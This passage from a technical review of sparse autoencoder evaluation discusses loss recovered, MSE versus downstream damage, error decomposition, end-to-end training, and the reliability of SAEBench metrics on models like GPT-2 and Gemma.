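A rise of 0.1 in cross-entropy is hard to judge by itself, so many papers, and the SAEBench test suite, convert it to loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{abl} - CE_{SAE}}{CE_{abl} - CE_{orig}}$$

$CE_{abl}$ is the model's loss when the researchers remove the activation altogether, usually by replacing it with zeros.

The zero vector is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and in the residual stream it removes everything that earlier layers have computed. The resulting loss is so high that almost any SAE looks good beside it. Braun and colleagues measured a loss of 3.14 for GPT-2 Small. Giving all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would produce a loss of 10.8. The table compares that baseline with two invented ones:

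| Loss with the activation ablated | Loss recovered if ΔCE is 0.145 | Loss recovered if ΔCE is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96.2% | 74.1% |
| 10.8 | 98.1% | 87.0% |
| 13 | 98.5% | 89.9% |

A ΔCE of 1 is severe because it reduces the typical probability of the correct token by 63%. But the SAE appears to recover 90% of the model's performance when compared with the weakest baseline.

Gao and colleagues criticise this scale and propose measuring how much compute it would take to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the spliced model. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on the zero-ablation scale, but splicing it in raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The two figures differ so much because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large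 reduction in compute.

The compute scale is easier to interpret, but it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which few researchers have. Reporting ΔCE with the original loss requires nothing extra and lets readers apply whatever baseline they prefer.

### When MSE predicts the damage

Gao and colleagues found a power law between MSE and downstream loss, $\Delta CE = a \cdot \text{MSE}^b$, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. On GPT-2 Small, with L0 held at 128, each SAE design followed a different line. TopK's advantage over earlier designs was larger on downstream loss than on MSE, so comparing them on MSE alone would have understated it.

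The weighted sum above suggests an explanation. If widening an SAE shrinks its errors without much changing their directions, the damage falls steadily with the MSE. A different design may leave errors in directions to which the model is more or less sensitive, so the same MSE can come with a different amount of damage. Changing $k$ after training had a similar effect. When Gao and colleagues let a TopK SAE use many more latents than in training, its MSE worsened substantially, but its downstream loss worsened less.

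MSE is therefore less reliable for comparing sparse autoencoders of different designs than for comparing those of the same design, as Bussmann and colleagues' comparison of BatchTopK with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B showed.

Comparisons between language models may be even riskier. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that explained variance can rise with model size at fixed sparsity while splicing in the SAE's reconstructions does more damage. The log attributes the rise to the larger variance of activations in bigger models. Uniform growth in variance would cancel out of the ratio, so this explanation works only if the extra variance lies mainly in directions that the SAE reconstructs well. The log describes its evidence as limited to the middle layers of the residual stream, a common setting, and offers no general scaling law.

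### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

Gurnee tested whether squared error is a good proxy by comparing SAE errors with random ones. He used SAEs with 24,576 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and about two million tokens of text. For each activation $x$, he drew a random vector at the same distance from $x$ as the SAE's reconstruction, so both had the same squared error, and substituted each for $x$ in separate runs. The SAE's reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

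He ruled out several simple explanations:

- Shrinkage was not the cause. Giving the original activation the reconstruction's length changed the output very little, and restoring the reconstruction's length did not help.
- Errors at successive tokens might have reinforced one another. But when he replaced a single token's activation, the SAE still did more than twice as much damage as the random error in almost every case.
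- Rare tokens did not explain the gap either, since it had no correlation with token frequency.

Gurnee compared the errors in individual reconstructions with 500 random errors of the same length, and found that many did about as much damage as a typical random error while others did far more. Tokens whose reconstruction errors did much more damage than random ones at one layer tended to have errors that did so at other layers too.

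He suspected that the random baseline might be unfair. If activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores the rest, about half of a random error's squared length lies in dimensions where it has no effect. Another possibility was that the L1 penalty had suppressed features that fire very often. GPT-2's information about a token's position, for example, spans about 20 dimensions, so an SAE may need 20 active latents for position alone.

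A commenter suggested that the large effect might be a good sign. In 768 dimensions, a random error of length 20 typically moves an activation by only about 0.7 along any one direction. An SAE that drops a feature of strength 20 makes an error of the same length, but all of it lies along a direction that later layers may use. SAE errors would then do more damage than random ones because they lie along real features. Gurnee thought the argument made sense, but the damage he had found was less uniform than it implied.

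### A more realistic baseline

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with random errors that resemble differences between real activations. For one baseline, they used the direction from one activation to another from unrelated text. For another, they used the direction between two artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

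Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors do much more damage than errors drawn evenly from all directions. The gap mostly closed when they compared SAE errors with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with various L0s produced almost the same KL divergence as the artificial differences. Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why the results varied considerably between layers.

Their baselines also correct earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel, who had moved each activation towards another one. That direction includes the negative of the original activation, so the move partly removed the original. These moves had larger effects than the new baselines, which leave out the original activation.

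SAE errors therefore no longer look "pathological", as Gurnee called them. But the correction supports his doubts about squared error, because two kinds of random error with the same length also had very different effects on the model.

Damage also grows unevenly with the length of the error. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened an SAE's error, the KL divergence hardly changed at first, then rose more steadily. Suppose errors shorter than 15 do no harm at some layer. Two errors of length 14 would be harmless, but in a pair with lengths 20 and 0, the longer error would do damage, even though the two pairs have about the same mean squared error (196 and 200).

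*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE latents lack the flat region found around real activations, even when they imitate the latents' statistics and geometry. So the model may depend on properties of activations that a list of active latents doesn't capture.

### The predictable part of the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map $B$ on 150,000 activations to predict the error from the activation, then tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE.

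Earlier examples show why some errors are linear functions of the activation and others are not. If an SAE has no latent for a feature at right angles to the rest, its error is the activation's component along that feature, which is linear. In the colour example, the SAE made no error on red alone or green alone, so a linear map that fitted those cases would predict no error on the mixture. But the squared error on the mixture was 0.75, because the two colours interfered in the encoder.

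Shrinkage also produces a linear error, since an SAE that returns half of every activation $x$ has the error $0.5x$. Engels and colleagues checked whether this explained their result. If it did, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

They measured the nonlinear rest by adding the predicted error back to the reconstruction:

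$$FVU_{nonlinear} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

Here FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, or normalised MSE. At middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the SAEs became wider at a fixed L0. The linear part shrank. Some invented figures illustrate the pattern:

| SAE | Total FVU | Share of error predicted linearly | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
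|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.30 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wide | 0.20 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Widening the SAE reduced its total error by a third. Only by splitting the error can a researcher see that all of this reduction came from one part, and that further widening could remove at most another 0.05. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear part. At other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat with width, though few SAEs were available there.

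When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trends to larger widths, the total error levelled off above its nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain even in a very wide SAE.

### Why the leftover is not plain noise

Gao and colleagues suggested that unstructured noise in the activations might explain the irreducible error in their scaling laws. Engels and colleagues found more structure in the error. Large SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones, and the nonlinear error on each token changed little as width grew. These findings alone do not rule out noise, because SAEs of every width would fail to reconstruct noise in an activation.

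Stronger evidence comes from adding the linear or nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and splicing the result into the model. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have had a slight advantage. The nonlinear error therefore contains something the model uses. SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the model also predicted 4–14% of the variance in the nonlinear error.

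The nonlinear part of an SAE's error does not seem to consist of ordinary features that a wider SAE would eventually learn. Engels and colleagues chose an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability.

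Their tentative explanation divides the error into missing features, a dense component that no sparse sum can represent, and error that the SAE itself introduces. They propose that the nonlinear part is mostly this introduced error. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, passed them through the SAE again and added known amounts of noise. Noise added to the output correlated at 0.90 with their estimate of introduced error, and noise added to the input correlated at 0.98 with their estimate of the dense component. The method did not work on sums of random vectors, so it may depend on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones.

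If most of this error came from the encoder choosing the wrong latents, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the decoders fixed and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower method that selects latents step by step. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Poor selection of latents therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, which could still come from wrong decoder directions or from structure that does not fit a sparse sum.

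### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues propose to stop training on MSE. Their end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the frozen language model and is trained to preserve the output:

$$L_{e2e} = KL(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $y$ is the original model's output distribution, $\hat{y}$ is the distribution after splicing, and $\phi$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss has no reconstruction error term, so $\hat{x}$ may differ greatly from $x$ as long as $\hat{y}$ stays close to $y$.

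That freedom creates a new problem, because the spliced model might reach the same predictions by a different route. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version that also compares activations at later layers:

$$L_{e2e+ds} = L_{e2e} + \frac{\beta_l}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

The SAE is at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE spliced in, and $\beta_l$ is a weight. The loss still doesn't penalise errors at layer $l$ itself.

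They trained SAEs with 46,080 latents at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and compared three that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

| Training | ΔCE | L0 | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| End-to-end | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 60% fewer active latents than the ordinary one, and the version with later layers needed 47% fewer, with a slightly lower ΔCE. At equal L0, both versions had less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's ΔCE. Making the ordinary SAE wider or doubling its training data did not noticeably close the gap.

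With the purely end-to-end SAE, the model seemed to compute its output differently, since activations at later layers were much further from the originals than with the ordinary SAE. Braun and colleagues also report that its features were not robust across random seeds. The second version largely corrected the difference in later activations, and its latents were at least as interpretable as those of an ordinary SAE. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

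Lee and Heimersheim tested how much latents influence GPT-2's output by adding the directions of inactive latents to its activations. At similar L0, latents from purely end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's output, had the least effect of the three kinds. The comparison may be unfair because end-to-end SAEs preserve more performance at the same L0, but it doesn't support the idea that training on the output gives each latent more influence over it.

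### A short finetune after MSE training

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, obtained most of the benefit more cheaply. He trained SAEs on MSE as usual and changed the loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, KL \Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{KL}$$

Karvonen recomputes $\alpha$ for each batch to keep the two terms equal in size, which matters because he saw ratios between them of 50 to 1,000. Unlike Braun and colleagues, he keeps the squared error at the SAE's own layer.

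This finetuning reduced ΔCE by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents and took about half the time. It did worse at 20 latents, where training had not converged.

Karvonen found that a rank-2 adjustment, which changes each weight matrix along only two directions, gave more than half the benefit of finetuning the whole SAE. Small corrections placed after the SAE gave about 60% of that benefit, but added little once he had finetuned the SAE. These results fit the idea that a few sensitive directions cause much of the damage from MSE training, though Karvonen did not identify them.

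He also tried finetuning on KL divergence alone. The language model's loss was almost the same as with the combined objective, but the MSE was significantly worse. So two SAEs can preserve the model's predictions almost equally well but have clearly different reconstruction errors.

### What preserved behaviour leaves open

Like MSE, the splicing test does not evaluate individual latents, because later layers receive only the reconstruction, which is the sum of the latents' contributions. Both dictionaries in the punctuation example and the 1,536-latent copy of GPT-2's activations would therefore give a ΔCE of 0, a KL divergence of 0 and a loss recovered of 100%.

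Like MSE, ΔCE averaged over ordinary text can hide rare failures. If an SAE misses a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000, and this raises the loss on those tokens by 2, the average rises by only 0.0002.

Karvonen's fully end-to-end SAEs had about the same cross-entropy as his finetuned ones but did worse on several SAEBench tests, including feature absorption. He suggests that training on consecutive tokens, which end-to-end methods require, may have harmed them. He also suggests that they may represent the model's computation more faithfully, and that the tests may favour neatly separated features even if the model doesn't use them. The similar cross-entropy scores don't show which explanation is right.

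## How SAEBench compares with reconstruction error, and how reliable it is

The SAEBench tests on which Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs did worse assess individual latents, which normalised MSE and ΔCE do not. Karvonen and colleagues built the suite because most papers on new SAE designs measured only whether reconstruction improved at a given sparsity. They released over 200 SAEs with it, in seven designs: the six listed at the start and P-anneal, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training.

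SAEBench trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0s from 20 to 640, on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. All the SAEs saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences between their scores cannot come from the training data.

### Eight metrics

SAEBench has one metric for reconstruction and seven for other properties. The software also computes MSE and explained variance, but the paper uses loss recovered as its measure of fidelity. Four of the eight metrics need only a short description:

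| Metric | Input | Procedure | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Ordinary text | Splice the SAE's reconstructions into the language model | The model's predictions survive |
| Automated interpretability | 1,000 latents and passages on which they fire | GPT-4o-mini describes each latent, then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate it | The descriptions predict when latents fire |
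| Feature absorption | Single words, with a probe for each first letter | Measure how much of the letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter | The main latents represent the letter themselves |
| Unlearning | Questions about dangerous biology and about unrelated subjects | Set biology latents to negative values whenever they fire | The model fails the biology questions but still answers the others |

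In the interpretability test, 10 of the 14 passages are drawn at random and rarely activate the latent. A judge who always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.8 is only about 9 percentage points better than that.

The absorption metric is broader than the rate that Chanin and colleagues first proposed, which counted a word only if the main latents were silent and one other latent dominated. Karvonen and colleagues also count partial absorption. For each word, they measure the main latents' contribution along the probe's direction, $M$, and the other latents' contribution, $A$. The absorption score is

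$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

If the main latent for S contributes 6 units on "short" and the "short" latent contributes 3, the score is 3/9, or 0.33. The paper reports one minus the average score, so higher is better. Its settings leave out the thresholds that would exclude weakly related latents, so any latent with a positive component along the probe's direction adds to $A$, even if the overlap is accidental.

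### Sparse probing and RAVEL

For sparse probing, the input consists of texts with yes-or-no labels for 35 tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, whether a review is positive, or which programming language a file uses. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues follow these steps:

1. They run 4,000 training texts through the SAE and average each latent's value over the tokens of a text.
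2. They pick the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 5.
3. They train a linear classifier on those latents alone and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

A high accuracy at $k = 1$ means that a single latent detects the concept. On Gemma 2 2B, single entries of the activation gave an accuracy of 0.65, and all the SAEs did significantly better. But SAEs of different designs, widths and sparsities all scored within a narrow range.

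Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing test, which tries to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the city, comes from RAVEL. RAVEL uses prompts about cities and Nobel Prize winners, and a trained mask selects which latent values to copy from one entity to the other. The score averages a cause score, for changing the target fact, and an isolation score, for preserving the others. For comparison, a supervised method that learns its own directions for each attribute scored 0.87.

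### Removing a concept with SCR and TPP

Karvonen and colleagues introduced the last two metrics because RAVEL and unlearning can succeed even if a concept is spread over many latents, since changing a few of them may be enough to alter the model's behaviour. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test because it removes a concept fully only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it.

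Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. The researchers train it to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which all professors are men and all nurses are women, so it relies partly on gender. They then find the $N$ latents most closely linked to gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

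$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

where $A_{base}$ and $A_{abl}$ are the classifier's accuracies before and after the removal, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. For example, if removing ten latents raises the accuracy from 0.65 to 0.74 and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. A high score means that a few latents contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

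Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. The researchers take texts from several classes, such as five professions, and train one probe per class. For each class $i$, they set its $N$ most relevant latents to zero and measure the accuracy of every probe. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the removal, the score is

$$S_{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

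The paper writes both differences in the opposite order, which would give a good SAE a negative score. If removing the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.15 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02 on average, this class contributes 0.13. A high TPP score means different classes rely on different latents.

After changing the latents for SCR and TPP, the researchers add the SAE's original reconstruction error back. If $L$ is the set of latents they remove, the classifier therefore receives

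$$x - \sum_{i \in L} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

which is the true activation minus the contributions of those latents. An SAE with a large reconstruction error isn't penalised for it directly, so SCR and TPP could in principle supply information that normalised MSE does not.

### Where the rankings part from the frontier

The order of the designs on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier is clear below an L0 of 100. Between 100 and 500, most designs are about equal, and only P-anneal and ReLU stay behind. The table sets the order at low L0 beside the other results from Karvonen and colleagues for SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B:

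| Design | Place on loss recovered, L0 below 100 | Results on other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | No clear lead |
| TopK | 2 | No clear lead |
| JumpReLU | 3 | No clear lead |
| Gated | 4 | More absorption than P-anneal |
| Matryoshka | 5 | Best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing at L0s of 40 to 200 |
| P-anneal | 6 | Less absorption than Gated |
| ReLU | 7 | Last on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but best on one-latent probing at L0s above 200 |

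Matryoshka, which ranked fifth on reconstruction, won five of the eight metrics. On the paper's website, Karvonen and colleagues describe it as only "near best" on sparse probing, so four of the wins are clear and one is marginal. They also report that TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU were often hard to tell apart on SAEBench. The reconstruction gains that researchers reported for these designs in 2024 brought little measurable improvement on the other metrics.

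Matryoshka's advantage was largest in the widest SAEs, often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and did not appear on SCR with Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the supervised tests to work.

Training details can also change a ranking. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs showed unusually little absorption. After the team improved the training method, ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption of any design. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents.

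Widening an SAE improves some metrics and worsens others. As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved in every design. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell in most designs but generally rose in Matryoshka SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, showed the same pattern, with better reconstruction and interpretability but worse absorption, SCR and TPP at larger widths. Karvonen and colleagues trained all widths on the same number of tokens, so some of the decline could be because the wider SAEs needed more training.

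SAEBench concludes that the sparsity-reconstruction frontier is "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. Its results support "not sufficient" more directly than "necessary". ReLU SAEs, which reconstruct worst, also did badly on most other metrics, but Matryoshka SAEs did well on other metrics without being near the top of the frontier. Good reconstruction may be necessary only up to some level, which the paper does not specify.

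No single L0 was best for every metric. Sparser SAEs were often easier to interpret, while denser ones reconstructed activations better and had less absorption. SAEs scored best on TPP and RAVEL at L0s above 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise, somewhat below the value of about 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing results. For a new design, Karvonen and colleagues advise training SAEs at several L0s between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. They advise against combining the metrics into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

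### How much the scores change between runs

These rankings depend on how reliable the underlying metrics are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench evaluations: sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes. The last is a newer form of sparse probing, which Chanin dates to after the SAEBench paper's publication. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits the classifier more carefully. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench and helped write its absorption metric, did not audit that metric, on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure general quality. He also left out unlearning.

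Chanin's first test measured noise in the metrics. Several of them involve random choices, such as which texts to sample or how to initialise a probe. Fixing the random seed makes these choices repeatable, but they can still affect the score. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different seeds, so any variation in the results had to come from the metric.

He then calculated how far apart two SAEs must score before a researcher who has tested each of them once can call the difference real. If one score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five runs to estimate $s$, the usual 95% threshold is

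$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
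| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With ten latents removed, another SAE would need more than twice this SAE's TPP score for a single run to show that it was better. According to Chanin's formula, averaging three runs per SAE lowers the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3, although he gives 1.6.

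RAVEL has low noise only when its cause and isolation scores are averaged. Each score alone had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, about 15 to 20 times that of the average. The two scores must therefore move in opposite directions from run to run, as some masks change the target fact more often and others preserve more of the remaining facts.

### Scores that fall as training continues

For the second test, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents on 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B, and evaluated each one at 28 points along the way. He assumed that a good metric should not decline as an SAE learns. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL improved throughout. SCR and TPP often fell. The table gives the change in score per billion training tokens for the two SAEs with 50 active latents:

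| Metric | Design | 10 latents removed | 20 removed | 50 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | BatchTopK | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP | Matryoshka | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| SCR | BatchTopK | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR | Matryoshka | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

TPP fell on all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents. SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs even at ten latents, the setting that Chanin treats as standard. For the SAE in the table, SCR at that setting fell by about 0.09 over the run, which is a large change given that the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.17.

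A falling score may reflect a worse SAE rather than a faulty metric. As earlier sections showed, minimising squared error under a sparsity limit can push latents away from the true features, so longer training might make an SAE worse at separating concepts. The results for ten latents are consistent with this explanation, since SCR fell for BatchTopK but not for the Matryoshka SAE in the table, whose training discourages absorption. To settle the matter, researchers need SAEs whose quality they can measure independently.

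### Agreement with known features

To get such SAEs, Chanin trained 35 in five designs on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*. He also built artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics. For example, a probe had to detect whether one of the known features, or a combination of two or three, was active, rather than identify a profession. He could not test RAVEL or automated interpretability this way because they need real text.

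He compared each metric's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by MCC, the average match between learned and true directions. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 (1 latent) | +0.76 (4) | +0.49 (16) |
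| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48 (1 latent) | +0.68 (4) | +0.87 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | +0.46 (100) | +0.60 (500) |
| SCR | +0.65 (10 latents) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |

Sparse probing did best, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is therefore better for identifying a poor SAE than for distinguishing a good one from a very good one.

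TPP failed at every setting. With ten latents removed, it improved during training but was unrelated to the SAEs' true quality. With 500 removed, it agreed fairly well with MCC but fell during training. It also agreed better with MCC when Chanin based the test on rare features that the SAEs were too narrow to represent, although he had expected no relation in that case.

SCR looks better at ten latents, with a correlation of 0.65. But Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, built from the true feature directions and strengths, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the number of latents to remove is fixed in advance. In a perfect dictionary, only one or two latents carry the unwanted feature, so the test also sets eight or nine others to zero, and these may carry information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents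 would lose less of that information. This would also explain why SCR agreed less with MCC as the test removed more latents.

The correlation for SCR also depended on details of the setup. It fell from 0.79 to 0.54 in one run when Chanin quadrupled the batch size used to train the probe. It ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the artificial data, though these figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

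### Two broken SAEs

A smaller experiment in the audit shows what the other metrics can miss. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent fired on the same tokens as before but added another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and the same L0 as the original. To save computation, he used fewer datasets than in the main tests, so these scores are comparable only with one another:

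| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on either kind of probing or on automated interpretability, because these use only the encoder. Normalised MSE would reveal the problem, since almost every active latent would add a wrong direction to the reconstruction. Probing and reconstruction error therefore complement each other, because probing tests when latents fire and reconstruction error tests the total that they add. Reconstruction error still doesn't test whether each latent has a meaning of its own.

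The random SAE's interpretability score was 0.694, close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "no". Its probing accuracy was about 0.74, since random projections of an activation still carry a good deal of information. RAVEL and SCR scores dropped sharply for both broken SAEs. TPP scores fell too, but they varied so much between runs on the original SAE (a standard deviation of 0.029) that the drop is hard to distinguish from noise.

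### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers who develop SAEs mostly compare small variations of one design. To reproduce this, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with 100 active latents. They differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes, from one to four, the training method drew at random for each step. He trained each version with three seeds and split the variation in every score into the parts due to the version, the seed and the point in training when he measured it.

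| Measure | Version | Training seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents alive | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Cosine similarity of input and reconstruction | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| MSE | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| sae-probes, five latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Cross-entropy after splicing | 16% | 12% | 72% |
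| TPP, 10 latents removed | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Noise alone would push the version's share above 20% less than one time in a thousand. Of the 34 measures, only those in the first seven rows pass this threshold. Chanin describes the first four as reconstruction metrics, but one of them, the share of live latents, measures something else, and the other three are nearly the same measurement in different units. The damage to the language model's predictions, which SAEBench uses as its main measure of reconstruction, does not pass.

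A low share may mean that the metric is too noisy to detect a difference, or that the four versions do not differ in the property it measures. Noise is the more likely explanation for sparse probing and SCR, because retraining the same version with a different seed changed the score more than switching to another version did.

MSE was also the most precise measure in the comparison of BatchTopK with Matryoshka. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs by the variation between repeated evaluations. The ratio was 14.2 for MSE and explained variance, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Part of MSE's lead comes from the choice of SAEs, because half of them had twice as many active latents as the others, which by itself lowers the error.

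MSE can be precise without being the right measure, as the Matching Pursuit SAE's low error and poor recovery showed. MSE ranked the four Matryoshka versions in the same order with all three seeds, and the version with the fewest nested dictionary sizes came first. Probing with five latents also gave a consistent winner, but it was the version with two nested sizes. Choosing by MSE would give a repeatable answer, but MSE measures only how much nested dictionaries worsen reconstruction, not how much they help separate features.

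### What remains of the case for Matryoshka

Two of Matryoshka's five wins came from SCR and TPP. Noise between runs is unlikely to explain its win on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30–40%, while the smallest reliable difference at their setting of 20 removed latents is about 12% of the score. However, it is unclear what a higher SCR score means.

Of the other three wins, the one on sparse probing was marginal, and scores on that metric change a lot when an SAE is retrained. RAVEL is precise enough for a clear difference to be trusted, but Chanin could not check it against known features. The audit did not cover absorption, where Matryoshka has a large lead, and researchers have tested absorption in language models almost only with the first letters of words. Matryoshka training also specifically targets absorption, so a good score on that metric does not show that the SAE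 is better in general.

The claim that the frontier misses something important has support apart from SCR and TPP. Absorption grows with width while reconstruction improves, and the experiments on artificial features in earlier sections show the same conflict without using SAEBench. The audit weakens the more specific claim that SAEBench can identify the best design. Chanin compared the rankings from different metrics and found an average correlation of 0.44 for SAEs that differed widely and 0.08 for the four similar versions.

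### SAEs against simpler methods

Even a reliable ranking of SAEs would leave open whether the best one is useful. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. Chanin cites three results from 2025 that point the same way:

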